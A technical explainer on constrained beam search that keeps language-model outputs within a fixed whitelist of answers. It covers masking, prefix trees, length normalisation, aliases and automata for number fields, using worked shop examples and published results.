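# Constrained beam search with answer whitelists: keeping language-model outputs inside a fixed set of allowed answers, and its costs

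## What does it mean to restrict a language model to a list of allowed answers?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its reply to a question can be a word, a paragraph or a page of code, but many uses allow only certain answers. Hospital billing software needs one diagnosis code from an official catalogue, and a bank sorting customer messages needs one of its own categories, spelled exactly as it is in the bank's database. In such cases, someone can list every acceptable answer before the model starts. Constrained decoding is the general name for methods that make a model follow a rule as it writes, by blocking any piece of text that would break the rule. One of the simplest rules is that the output must match one of the complete answers on a fixed list.

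Suppose an online shop's complaints form has a reason field that accepts only "late delivery", "damaged item", "wrong item" or "refund". A customer writes that a teapot arrived with its lid in two pieces, and the shop uses a language model to fill in the field. The right entry is "damaged item", but an unrestricted model might write "The customer received a broken teapot", "broken item" or "damaged in transit". Although a human clerk would understand all of these, the shop's database rejects them because they don't exactly match any of the four entries.

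### How a model writes an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text ranging from one character to a whole word. In Gemma 4, a family of models from Google, the label "very positive" is two tokens, "very" followed by "positive" (Cook and Song, 2026, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*). A model's vocabulary is the set of all its tokens, and it ranges from 32,000 to 262,000 entries in the seven model families that Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) examined in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*.

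At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A selection rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. Writing stops when the rule picks the end token, a special token that closes the answer. The end token distinguishes "damaged item" from "damaged item, lid missing", because it follows "item" in the first answer but not in the second.

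Suppose that each word in the shop's example is one token, and that the model, given the complaint, assigns these probabilities to the first token: 0.40 to "damaged", 0.30 to "broken", 0.20 to "The", 0.05 to "wrong", 0.03 to "late" and 0.02 to "refund". (The numbers are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over its whole vocabulary.) After "damaged" it gives 0.5 to "item", and after "damaged item" it gives 0.9 to the end token. The joint probability of the whole answer is the product of these, 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, write the general form as a product over steps. For an input x and an answer of n tokens it reads

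p(answer | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(end | x, y₁ … yₙ)

Each factor depends on the input and on everything the model has already written. Software usually adds the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors, which ranks answers in the same order.

The simplest selection rule is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Here it takes "damaged", then "item", then the end token, and the shop gets the entry it needs. But if the model had put 0.41 on "The", greedy decoding would have started with "The" and gone on to write a sentence. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so out of a hundred runs about forty would begin with "damaged", thirty with "broken" and twenty with "The". Greedy decoding returns the same reply on every run, while sampling gives more varied replies, some of them improbable and possibly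 poor. Columbia University's lecture notes *Generation Algorithms* describe this trade-off.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely answer, because that answer may not start with the most likely token. In a toy example from Hugging Face's tutorial *How to generate text*, greedy decoding produces "The nice woman", which has a joint probability of 0.2. The joint probability of "The dog has" is 0.36, even though "dog" is less likely than "nice" to follow "The". Scoring every possible answer would avoid the mistake, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token answers.

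Beam search is the usual compromise. At each step it extends every partial answer it has kept, then keeps only the most probable few. The number kept is the beam width; Hokamp and Liu used 10. In the toy example, a width of two is enough to keep "The dog" for one more step and so find "The dog has". Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the best answer overall. It can even return a less probable answer than greedy decoding if the greedy path drops out of the beam partway through. Hokamp and Liu also cite work in which wider beams made some translation systems worse.

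### The whitelist and the mask

Beam search alone may still return a disallowed answer such as "broken item", since that may well be among the most probable. To prevent this, the shop can use a whitelist W, the finite set of complete answers that the model may give. The shop's whitelist has four members.

Masking enforces the whitelist one token at a time. Before the selection rule picks, the software looks up which tokens could still lead to a member of W, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. Xu and Bouyarmane give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

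masked p(t) = p(t) / Z if token t is allowed at this point, and 0 if it is not

Z is the feasible mass, the total probability that the model gave to the allowed next tokens. In the example, the allowed first tokens are "damaged", "wrong", "late" and "refund", and Z is 0.50. Masking removes "broken" and "The" and rescales the allowed tokens to 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. If the rule picks "damaged", the whitelist allows only "item" next, and then only the end token. The model cannot output "damaged in transit", even if it gives that phrase a high probability.

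The allowed tokens change with every step, so the software has to work them out again as the answer grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates this with JSON, a common data format. In its example, an opening brace is valid at the start but not once the model is partway through a field name. For a whitelist, software commonly stores the answers in a prefix tree (or trie), where answers with the same beginning share a path.

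A mask doesn't change the model's weights, and it works with any selection rule, including greedy decoding, sampling and beam search. Constrained beam search with a whitelist is beam search limited to the paths the mask allows. Masking requires access to the probabilities at every step, so people who use a model through a company's API can use a mask only if the company provides one.

### Prompts, blocked words and required words

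The obvious alternative is a prompt that lists the four entries and tells the model to reply with only one of them. This makes the allowed answers more likely, often much more likely, but other answers remain possible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its developer documentation page *Structured outputs* of format violations "even with careful prompting".

How often a model answers outside the list depends heavily on the list. Xu and Bouyarmane tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four public datasets with between 42 and 150 options, instructing them to output only the chosen option. Validity, the share of outputs that are on the whitelist, ranged from 6.6% to 99.8% and reached 95% in only 8 of the 24 pairings of model and dataset. It was lowest for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on a dataset of 77 types of bank customer request with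 heavily overlapping names. The same model's validity was 96.4% when it sorted questions into 42 types.

Cook and Song found far fewer failures when they tested eleven open-weight models on five datasets, including the same bank requests. The smallest Gemma 4 model gave an unusable reply in 0.22% of cases, and the largest in 0.01%. In most of the departures they describe, the model added a bullet point, the word "Answer:" or markdown formatting around a label.

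Newer models explain only part of the gap between the two papers, because both tested Qwen3-8B. Xu and Bouyarmane found that about 22% of its answers to the bank requests were not on the list. Cook and Song found that a mask corrected a wrong or unreadable plain-text reply from the same model in just 0.03% of cases. Their prompts were fuller, with separate sections for context, format and permitted labels, and their scoring was probably more forgiving, since they searched each plain-text reply for a known label. A good prompt and a capable model may be enough for a small operation, but at a million records a day, an error rate of 0.01% still means a hundred unusable entries.

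Blocking listed words uses the same operation as masking, setting some probabilities to zero, but the developer lists what must not appear and leaves everything else open. In *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) used a simple rule of this sort to keep photo captions from using the same word twice in a row. Blocking suits a known problem like this one, but it suits the complaints form badly, because a shop that blocks "broken" can still get "cracked" or "smashed" and could never list every phrase it needed to block.

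Requiring certain words is weaker in another way, because only a whitelist fixes the entire reply. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a caption that must include "chair" or "chairs" and also "desk" or "table"; the model chooses the remaining words and their order. If the shop required one of its four entries to appear somewhere in the reply, "This is not a late delivery, the lid is broken" would pass.

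### From captions to commercial interfaces

Beam search with required words came first. Anderson and colleagues wanted to caption objects that were missing from their model's training captions, so they used a separate program to tag the objects and required beam search to include the tags in the caption. Hokamp and Liu did the equivalent for translation, where a client may require particular technical terms.

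Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *An end-to-end Generative Retrieval Method for Sponsored Search Engine*, moved to a closed list. Their system at Baidu, the Chinese search company, turned a user's query directly into advertising keywords, and only keywords that advertisers had submitted were useful. They judged that generating many candidates and discarding the invalid ones would be too slow for a service with a response time of around 200 milliseconds, so they put a prefix tree of the keywords inside the beam search. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, did the same with the titles of about six million Wikipedia articles, so that a model could name the article that a passage refers to. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and mistaken matches, their system averaged 88.8 with constraints and 79.6 without.

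Each of the four papers used a model trained for one narrow task, and three used recurrent networks, an older design. Their search methods carried over to newer models, but their quality scores are a poor guide to how well a current general-purpose model would perform.

OpenAI added constrained output to its commercial interface in August 2024, crediting open-source tools such as Outlines and Guidance. A developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields that a reply must contain, and can make any field an enum, whose value must come from a listed set of strings. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enum values in one schema. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a model with special training matched the schema 93% of the time, and adding the mask raised that to 100%. Anthropic opened a public beta in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026, according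 to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

### Allowed and right

Every output can be valid even when accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, is very low. Xu and Bouyarmane restricted a model to the 74,719 codes in the 2026 American catalogue of diagnoses. The mask guaranteed that every answer was a real code, but the model's accuracy was 0%. They attributed this to the model's limited ability, and it also scored 0% when they let it write freely and then matched its reply to the nearest code.

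Poor inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. If a customer uses the complaints form to ask about opening hours, the mask will still force the model to output one of the four entries, perhaps "refund", and the database will accept it. In its current guide, OpenAI warns developers that input unrelated to the schema can lead to made-up values. The shop could add an option such as "none of these" to its whitelist, though the model would still have to pick it when it applies.

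The mask is meant to keep the model's answer on the allowed list, but whether that answer is correct depends on the model, the prompt, the choice of list and sometimes the mask itself.

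## How does beam search find an answer inside the list?

A mask usually leaves several allowed answers, and constrained beam search chooses among them. De Cao and colleagues used essentially the procedure below to pick Wikipedia titles.

1. Build a prefix tree from the whitelist. Each branch is one token, and each allowed answer is a path that starts at the root. Mark the points where an answer is complete.
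2. Start at the root with one empty partial answer, whose probability is 1.
3. For each partial answer, find its place in the tree and mask every token that is not a child of that node. Leave the end token open only where an answer is complete.
4. Extend each partial answer by every token still open, and multiply its probability by the model's own probability for that token.
5. Rank all the extended answers by joint probability and keep the best few, up to the beam width. An answer that has taken the end token is finished.
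6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no unfinished answer has a higher probability than the best finished one.
7. Return the finished answer with the highest joint probability.

Stopping at step 6 is safe because no token has a probability above 1, so a partial answer can't become more probable as it grows. Since programs work with logarithms, they mask a token by setting its log-probability to minus infinity, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes. A single blocked token makes the whole answer's log-probability minus infinity, which ranks it below any answer that stays on the list.

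### A worked example

Suppose the online shop also uses a model to sort refund requests, with four allowed outcomes: "approve", "approve with conditions", "refer to manager" and "reject". If each word is one token, the prefix tree looks like this:

```
start
├── approve                 (answer complete)
│   └── with
│       └── conditions      (answer complete)
├── refer
│   └── to
│       └── manager         (answer complete)
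└── reject                  (answer complete)
```

For one request, the model gives the first token these (invented) probabilities: 0.30 for "approve", 0.25 for "reject", 0.05 for "refer" and 0.40 for everything else. After "approve" it gives 0.2 to the end token, 0.5 to "with" and 0.3 to other tokens. After "approve with" it gives 0.8 to "conditions", and then 0.9 to the end token. After "reject" the end token gets 0.9. After "refer", the tokens "to", "manager" and the end token get 0.9 each in turn. The joint probabilities are:

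- approve: 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.060
- approve with conditions: 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.108
- refer to manager: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.036
- reject: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225

They add up to 0.429. This is P(W), the total probability that the unrestricted model gives to all the whitelisted answers together.

Greedy decoding with a mask starts with "approve", because 0.30 is the highest allowed probability. It then chooses "with" (0.5) over the end token (0.2), after which the tree has only one path. It returns "approve with conditions", although "reject" is more than twice as probable.

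Beam search with a width of 2 finds "reject":

| Step | Extended answers and joint probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve 0.300, reject 0.250, refer 0.050 | approve, reject |
| 2 | reject + end 0.225, approve with 0.150, approve + end 0.060 | reject (finished), approve with |

The search can stop after step 2 because "approve with" has already fallen to 0.150. If it had continued, "approve with conditions" would have finished at 0.108.

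Greedy decoding picks the wrong answer because the 0.30 for "approve" is the total probability of every text that starts with that word. The answer "approve" alone gets 0.06, texts that continue with "with" get 0.15, and continuations that aren't on the list get 0.09. Nearly all of the 0.25 for "reject" goes to a single allowed answer.

"Reject" may still be the wrong decision. If the shop's policy calls for a conditional refund, greedy decoding happened to get it right and beam search got it wrong. Beam search comes closer to the allowed answer with the highest probability under the model, which helps only as far as the model's probabilities are good.

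### When one answer is the beginning of another

"Approve" is a complete answer and also the start of a longer one, so the mask at that node must allow both the end token and "with". Xu and Bouyarmane handle the same situation with the function names "get" and "get_user" by marking the end of "get" as a place to either stop or continue.

A program that ends the answer as soon as it matches a list entry can never output "approve with conditions", and one that allows the end token only where the path runs out can never output "approve". *GRAFT* (2026), a system for finding scientific papers by generating their identifiers, forces the end token when the path runs out and discards any sequence that stops elsewhere. This works when no identifier is the beginning of another, but on the refund list it would exclude "approve".

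The score must also include the end token's probability. Without it, "approve" scores 0.30 and "approve with conditions" scores 0.12. The longer answer would almost never win, whatever the request, because its score is the score of "approve" multiplied by more probabilities, none above 1. With the end token, the scores are 0.060 and 0.108, so the longer answer wins.

### Pruning errors

Once beam search drops the beginning of a good answer, it cannot go back and recover that answer. Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decoding?*, call this failure prefix pruning. In ordinary text generation, the model can often still produce the same answer in other words. A whitelist gives each answer one fixed spelling, so the search can no longer produce an answer after dropping its beginning, as *Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval* (2024) points out.

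*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Mona Lisa is housed in the Musée du Louvre in Paris." The model has to name the museum from a catalogue that contains "Louvre Museum" and "Musée d'Orsay" but not "Musée du Louvre". Greedy decoding begins with "Musée", the most likely start. The mask then blocks "du Louvre", and the model can end up with "Musée d'Orsay", which is on the list but wrong. Beam search can keep "Louvre" as an alternative beginning and finish with "Louvre Museum".

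This rescue works only if the search doesn't rescale the model's probabilities after each mask. Suppose the catalogue holds just those two museums, and the model gives 0.60 to "Musée" and 0.20 to "Louvre". After "Musée" it gives 0.01 to "d'Orsay", and after "Louvre" it gives 0.70 to "Museum". Leaving out the end token, the joint probabilities are 0.006 and 0.14, so "Louvre Museum" ranks first. If the software rescales at each step, "d'Orsay" and "Museum" each get probability 1, because each is the only allowed continuation. "Musée d'Orsay" then ranks first at any beam width, with 0.75 against 0.25.

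De Cao and colleagues tried masking the log-probabilities with and without rescaling the remaining ones, and chose not to rescale because leaving them unchanged worked better. Rescaling is one source of distortion, the difference between what masking produces and the model's own preferences among the allowed answers.

### How wide should the beam be?

Geng and colleagues tested beam widths on a harder task than choosing one label. The model had to extract facts from a text as entity-relation-entity triples, choosing from 1.5 million entity names and 857 relations. They used two LLaMA-2 models, which Meta released in 2023, and measured F1 on the Wiki-NRE dataset.

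| Beam width | F1, 7-billion-parameter model | F1, 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 25.8 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| 8 | 33.4 | 37.7 |

Going from one beam to two added 7.0 and 5.2 points. Going from two to eight added almost nothing, and the scores have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. For the larger model, though, the same change from two to eight raised precision (the share of extracted facts that were correct) from 35.9% to 39.6% and lowered recall (the share of correct facts it found) from 39.6% to 36.0%.

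The paper mainly proposed a method, SketchGCD, for models whose probabilities are hidden. Many companies didn't let users apply a mask to their models, so Geng and colleagues had the commercial model write an unconstrained draft and a small open model rewrite it under the constraint. SketchGCD raised GPT-4's F1 from 43.6 to 46.1 on Wiki-NRE and from 45.2 to 52.4 on a second dataset. Direct masking did better wherever it was possible. On the second dataset, LLaMA-2-70B scored 55.8 when masked directly and 43.6 when the small model rewrote its drafts. Several companies now offer masks, so fewer developers need the workaround.

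The right beam width depends partly on how many answers the system must return. De Cao and colleagues needed one title and used small beams, such as 10, on a list of about six million. Their titles average six tokens, and the amount of searching depends on beam width and title length, not on the size of the list. *GRAFT* returns 50 papers per query, so it keeps 50 beams. Mekonnen and colleagues, also doing document search, used 100 by default.

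A ranked list is harder to get right than a single best answer. Suppose a search with a beam of width 2 has to return the two most probable entries in a catalogue. One entry begins with the token A and has probability 0.20, ten begin with B and have probability 0.03 each, and one begins with C and has probability 0.10. After the first token, the totals are 0.30 for B, 0.20 for A and 0.10 for C, so the beam drops C. The search correctly ranks the A entry first, but second place goes to a B entry with probability 0.03 instead of the C entry with 0.10.

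Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, proved a general version of this. For some distributions with a few strong answers and a long tail of weak ones, beam search always finds the top answer but misses many of the top k. The proof assumes the model's estimates of each document's relevance are exact, so the failure comes from the search and better training wouldn't remove it.

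The order of tokens within an answer can matter too. In *Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking*, De Cao, Wu and colleagues (2021) extended the Wikipedia system to about 89 million names in more than 100 languages, and tried putting the language code before or after the name. Putting the code first narrows the search to one language early, but a small beam may drop the right language at the first step. If the code comes last, the search chooses the name before the language. They saw no difference in results, so the risk was small for their data.

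Another remedy is to give a bonus to beginnings that lead to promising answers. *Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval* first makes a quick, rough estimate of how well each document fits the query. During the beam search, each partial identifier gets a bonus equal to the highest rough score among the shortlisted documents whose identifiers begin that way, or zero if there are none. In the refund example, "approve" leads "reject" by only 0.18 in log-probability at the first token, so even greedy decoding would pick "reject" if its bonus were more than 0.18 larger.

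Mekonnen and colleagues reran the method with its published model and confirmed the main results, including that guided search does well with smaller beams. They also found that spelling mistakes in the query could change the shortlist so much that the bonus gave hardly any guidance. The shortlist held 1,000 documents by default, so the method suits very large lists. Widening the beam is simpler when there are only a few dozen answers.

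### Long answers and length penalties

Each extra token multiplies the joint probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. *WIDE* (2026) describes a severe case in search across different media, where each identifier is a sequence of codes for an item's features. If the query gives no evidence about a feature, the model spreads its probability over many codes, but the search must still choose one from the tree. A partial answer that matches everything in the query can then score poorly because of low-probability codes for features the query never mentioned. The paper's remedy is to let the model output a wildcard in those positions.

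The usual correction is a length penalty or length normalisation, which typically ranks answers by their average log-probability per token. Both *GRAFT* and *FlashTrie* (2026), a fast search program for graphics chips, rank this way. In terms of probability, it means taking the nth root of the joint probability of an answer with n tokens. It changes the result in the refund example:

| Answer | Joint probability | Tokens, with end token | Average per token |
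|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.060 | 2 | 0.245 |
| approve with conditions | 0.108 | 4 | 0.573 |
| refer to manager | 0.036 | 4 | 0.437 |
| reject | 0.225 | 2 | 0.474 |

"Approve with conditions" now scores highest, and "refer to manager", the least probable answer, scores just below "reject". Both gain from predictable endings. Once the model has written "refer", the remaining words are very probable, which raises the average.

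Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, measured both effects on eight classification datasets. With joint probability, Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. With averaging, it chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &". For the 8-billion-parameter version, average F1 was 54.2 with joint probability and 54.7 with averaging. Averaging raised F1 from 55.9 to 64.1 on a dataset with 150 labels and lowered it from 37.8 to 36.3 on one with 77. These results suggest that a length penalty mostly replaces a bias toward short labels with a bias toward labels whose later words are predictable.

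Their own method divides a label's per-token average by the average the same label gets when the input is empty or meaningless, such as "N/A". This removes some of the advantage a label has regardless of the question. It raised average F1 to 63.5, although joint probability did better on the two datasets with only four and five labels. The prompts contained five examples but no list of labels, so the gains may be smaller where the prompt names every allowed answer, as the shop's would.

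Length normalisation also affects when the search can stop, because an answer's average can rise as it grows. After two tokens, "approve with" has an average of 0.387, behind the finished answer "reject" at 0.474, but the completed answer reaches 0.573. A program that stops as soon as a finished answer leads would return "reject".

### Scoring every answer

With a short list, the software can skip the search, compute the joint probability of every answer and pick the highest. The four refund outcomes contain 12 tokens including the end tokens, and because two of them begin with "approve", the model needs to compute probabilities at only eight points in the tree. This gives the exact ranking, with no pruning errors. A beam as wide as the whitelist also gives the exact ranking, because each partial answer leads to at least one entry that the others don't, so the beam never has to drop one.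 De Cao and colleagues used beam search only because scoring six million titles for each question would have taken too much computation.

Scoring everything still leaves the choice of score. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, offers three methods in its documentation:

- The default picks the option with the highest average log-probability per token. The documentation warns that even strong models will fail on the capital of France if the options are "Paris" and "Antidisestablishmentarianism", since the long word's later tokens are nearly certain once it has begun.
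- Greedy token selection looks at the first token only. Asked for a US president, with the options "Donald Duck" and "Millard Fillmore", it picks the duck.
- A third method divides out how likely the option's tokens are without the question, at the cost of an extra call to the model.

On the refund numbers, SGLang's default would choose "approve with conditions". *Multiple choice normalization*, a post from EleutherAI, a research group whose model-testing software is widely used, describes another option, the average per byte (roughly per character). Unlike the average per token, it doesn't depend on how a particular model splits words. It still favors long, predictable answers, and "approve with conditions" beats "reject" by an even wider margin per character.

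For the refund list, joint probability with the end token included is the easiest score to justify, because it is the probability that the unrestricted model would write exactly that answer and stop. The shop would have to measure on its own cases whether this score picks the right answer more often than the others.

### Trees over tokens and trees over characters

The example treated each word as one token, but a real model can often produce the same text from different tokens. Xu and Bouyarmane illustrate this with the tool name "medical_billing", which a model might write as "medical", "_bill" and "ing", or as "med", "ical" and "_billing". The model treats these as different sequences even though the text is the same.

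De Cao and colleagues built their tree from tokens. The software splits each title once, in the tokenizer's standard way, and stores the result, so the allowed tokens at any node are its children. This is easy to program, but it ties the list to one tokenization. If the stored path begins with "medical", the mask blocks "med", even though "med" could lead to the same allowed answer. The developer also has to rebuild the tree for any model with a different vocabulary. Many tokenizers give a word different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it, so a list prepared without the space can block the tokens that the model would normally use.

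A tree over characters avoids this. Xu and Bouyarmane show one for "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". The three names share the path m-e-d-i-c-a-l-_ and then split, so the tree stores 28 characters instead of 44. For each node, the software then finds which tokens in the model's vocabulary spell a path that stays inside the tree. In their small example vocabulary, only "medical" fits at the root. After it, "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec" fit, and after "_bill" only "ing" does. If the vocabulary also contained "med", the root would allow that too. The mask blocks a token like "_billings" because it would run past the end of an answer.

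The extra freedom could cause problems. Xu and Bouyarmane cite a warning by Cognetta and Okazaki that models respond to the exact tokens, not to the text they spell, so an unusual tokenization could lower quality. In beam search, two tokenizations of one answer can also take up two places in the beam and split that answer's probability. Xu and Bouyarmane ran Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding on lists of 500 to 5,000 tool names, with 100 samples per list, and the two kinds of tree produced identical token sequences every time. That is reassuring for ordinary names, but the experiment covered only one model and didn't use beam search. For lists of odd codes or rare spellings, a developer could enforce the standard tokenization on top of the character tree.

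### The library function that supplies the allowed tokens

In Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used open-source library, a developer connects a prefix tree to the search through a parameter called `prefix_allowed_tokens_fn`. It takes a function that the library calls at every step with the tokens so far and the number of the request, and that returns the tokens allowed next. For the refund list, the function would return "with" and the end token after "approve". The parameter is still available in version 5.9.0, current in May 2026, whose documentation lists it under the name PrefixConstrainedLogitsProcessor and cites De Cao and colleagues' paper.

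According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, beam search passes log-probabilities to functions of this kind. Masking the disallowed tokens leaves the allowed ones with the model's own values, as in De Cao and colleagues' system. For most current models, the tokens the function receives include the prompt, so it has to skip the prompt before looking anything up in the tree. A developer who wants to rank answers by joint probability should also make sure the library's `length_penalty` setting for beam search is 0.

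The library's "constrained beam search" feature can force required words into the output, such as the formal "Sie" in a German translation, but it doesn't restrict the output to a whitelist. Hugging Face now distributes it as a separate community add-on that developers have to load by name. Someone who searches for the whitelist method by its usual name, "constrained beam search," may well find this tool first.

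## How is the list built for categories, numbers and free text?

The developer writes the whitelist before the search runs, and the work involved depends on what the field holds. A category field usually needs a short, carefully spelled list. A number field may allow so many values that a small set of rules has to replace the list. Free text has no list of allowed answers, so the developer has to settle for a more limited constraint.

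### Categories

The shop's customers and staff describe the same problem in many ways, such as "broken", "cracked", "smashed in the post" and "DAMAGED ITEM". The developer picks one canonical string for each category, in this case "damaged item", and treats the rest as aliases. Only the canonical string may reach the database.

The simplest way to handle aliases is to put them in the prompt. A line such as "damaged item: anything broken, cracked or leaking" explains the category, and the whitelist keeps its four entries. The developer can also put the aliases on the whitelist and convert them afterwards with a lookup table. In the invented numbers for the complaints form, "broken" had a probability of 0.30 as the first token. If "item" and the end token are as likely after it as they are after "damaged", then "broken item" has a joint probability of 0.135, against 0.18 for "damaged item".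 Both mean the same category, so the software should add their probabilities, which gives 0.315. If it takes the single most likely string, a rival category with one spelling and a probability of 0.20 wins. Adding is reliable only when the software scores every entry, because a beam search may have dropped some of the aliases.

Two strings can look the same but differ because one ends in a stray space, or because "é" is one character in one string and a plain "e" followed by a separate accent mark in the other. The developer should remove these differences before building the tree and then choose one capitalization style. "Damaged item" and "DAMAGED_ITEM" break into different tokens, so the choice affects the model's probabilities. If the database needs DAMAGED_ITEM or a number such as 4071, the model can write the plain phrase and the lookup table can convert it to the code.

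Besides "none of these", the list often needs a second abstention option, "not stated", for messages such as "I want to complain" that give no reason. Keeping the two separate is useful because a rising number of "none of these" answers suggests that the shop's list is missing a category. In a schema, "not stated" is usually represented by null, JSON's marker for a missing value. OpenAI requires every field to appear in the reply, so its guide makes a field optional by allowing null as one of the field's types. Its example is a temperature unit with an enum of "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must satisfy both the type and the enum, so it is safer to add null to the enum as well.

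### Splitting a large code system

The American catalogue of 74,719 diagnosis codes is too long to put in most prompts, so the model has to generate a code without the list in its prompt. Each code starts with a letter and two more characters that identify a general condition, and later characters add detail. Because related codes share their first characters, Xu and Bouyarmane could store the catalogue's 555,723 characters in a tree of 104,709 nodes.

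A developer can use the same structure to split the choice into steps. The model first picks a chapter, such as injuries, then a group within it, and finally a code from that group's list, which is short enough for the prompt. With K entries in G equal groups, the longest list the model has to choose from has G or K/G entries, whichever is larger. Xu and Bouyarmane point out that this length is smallest when G is the square root of K, which for the diagnosis codes gives about 273 groups of about 273 codes. Real catalogues are less even, and a grouping that doctors recognise is probably more useful than an even one.

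The model may choose the wrong group at an early step, and the mask then blocks the right code. For a patient with a broken wrist, a model would naturally pick the catalogue's group for injuries to the wrist, hand and fingers. But the most common kind of broken wrist is a fracture of the lower end of the radius, which the catalogue places under injuries to the elbow and forearm. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the two or three most probable groups and merging their codes into one final list, or by listing the same code under both groups.

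Splitting may not be enough for a weak model. The system that scored 0% on the diagnosis codes already combined a tree with a version of splitting, and it scored only 4% on an invented catalogue of 1,500 product names. Xu and Bouyarmane call splitting a preliminary idea that needs more testing.

### Numbers

For a small range, the developer can simply list every number. Ages from 0 to 120 give 121 strings. If the model writes one digit at a time, the tree allows the following:

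| Written so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| nothing | any digit |
| 0 | end token |
| 1 | end token or any digit |
| 2 to 9 | end token or any digit |
| 10 or 11 | end token or any digit |
| 12 | end token or 0 |
| 13 to 99 | end token |
| 100 to 120 | end token |

After "1", the model can stop at age 1 or add a digit to make any age from 10 to 19. After "12", it can stop or add a 0 to make 120. After "13", it has to stop.

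Most of this tree is repetition. It has 122 nodes, counting the root, but 13, 57 and 104 all have the same future, which is to stop. A finite automaton merges such nodes. It consists of a set of states and the permitted moves between them, and it needs to remember only what affects the next character. For ages, five states are enough: the start, "1", "12", the finished numbers, and a shared state for 2 to 9, 10 and 11, after which one more digit of any kind may follow. (Xu and Bouyarmane write that the tree for a finite list is already the smallest possible automaton. That holds only when no two beginnings have the same set of endings, as the ages show, but their tree still allows exactly the right strings.)

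The saving matters for prices. From 0.00 to 999.99 there are 100,000 strings, and a character tree for them has 112,001 nodes. An automaton needs seven states:

| State | Reached after | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 0 leads to D, 1 to 9 lead to B |
| B | one digit, such as 4 | a digit leads to C, the point to E |
| C | two digits, such as 47 | a digit leads to D, the point to E |
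| D | 0, or three digits | the point leads to E |
| E | the point | a digit leads to F |
| F | one decimal | a digit leads to G |
| G | two decimals | end token |

The price 47.50 takes the path A, B, C, E, F, G. The automaton rejects "047.50" because only the decimal point may follow a leading zero, and it rejects "47.5" because F has no end token. A ceiling of 749.99 would add a few states, since the decimal point must come next when the first digit is 7 and the second is 5 or more.

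Automata can also enforce some arithmetic rules. Suppose a pharmacy sells tablets in strips of seven and accepts only multiples of 7. The automaton keeps the remainder r of the number so far, and a new digit d changes it to the remainder of 10r + d. After "3" the remainder is 3, and after "35" it is 0, so the number may end there. After "36" the remainder is 1, so the mask blocks the end token. A model that would otherwise have stopped at 36 has to add a digit, and adding a 4 turns 36 tablets into 364, so the developer should also set a sensible maximum.

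Ranges fail in a similar way. If a typo in a document gives a patient's age as 134, the mask lets the model write "13" and then allows only the end token. The database receives a plausible age of 13, which is harder to notice than 134. An "out of range" option would help if the model chose it. Alternatively, the model can copy the number as written and ordinary software can check the range afterwards, so that an impossible age causes an error message.

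Many tokenizers have single tokens for groups of digits, such as "12" or "120". As with a character tree, the software checks each token by running all its characters through the automaton. At the start of an age, the token "120" passes and "125" fails on its last digit. After "1", the token "20" passes and "30" fails. For prices, a token such as ".50" can move from C to G in one step.

OpenAI lets developers set a minimum, a maximum and a required multiple for a number. It also accepts regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that software can turn into an automaton. The regular expression for the price format is `(0|[1-9][0-9]{0,2})\.[0-9]{2}`. OpenAI doesn't support these rules for fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further, so the customer's software has to check the values.

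### Precision, leading zeros, units and dates

Each amount should have one spelling. If the list allows both 12.5 and 12.50, the two strings split the probability of one price, just as aliases do. Always writing two decimals solves this, but it also turns "about 12 pounds" into 12.00, which looks more exact than the source. The list also needs one convention for thousands separators, since 1,250.00 in Britain is written 1.250,00 in Germany.

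Whether to allow leading zeros depends on whether the field is really a number. An age of "07" is a mistake, but in the American postal code 02139 the zero is part of the code. JSON doesn't allow a number to start with an extra zero, so a numeric field would lose it. The developer should therefore treat postal codes, account numbers and order numbers as text with a fixed pattern.

The simplest way to handle units is to allow one per field and put it in the field's name, as in "weight in grams". The model then has to convert values given in other units, and it can make mistakes. If the unit is instead an enum beside the number, the model can copy both, and ordinary software can convert them reliably.

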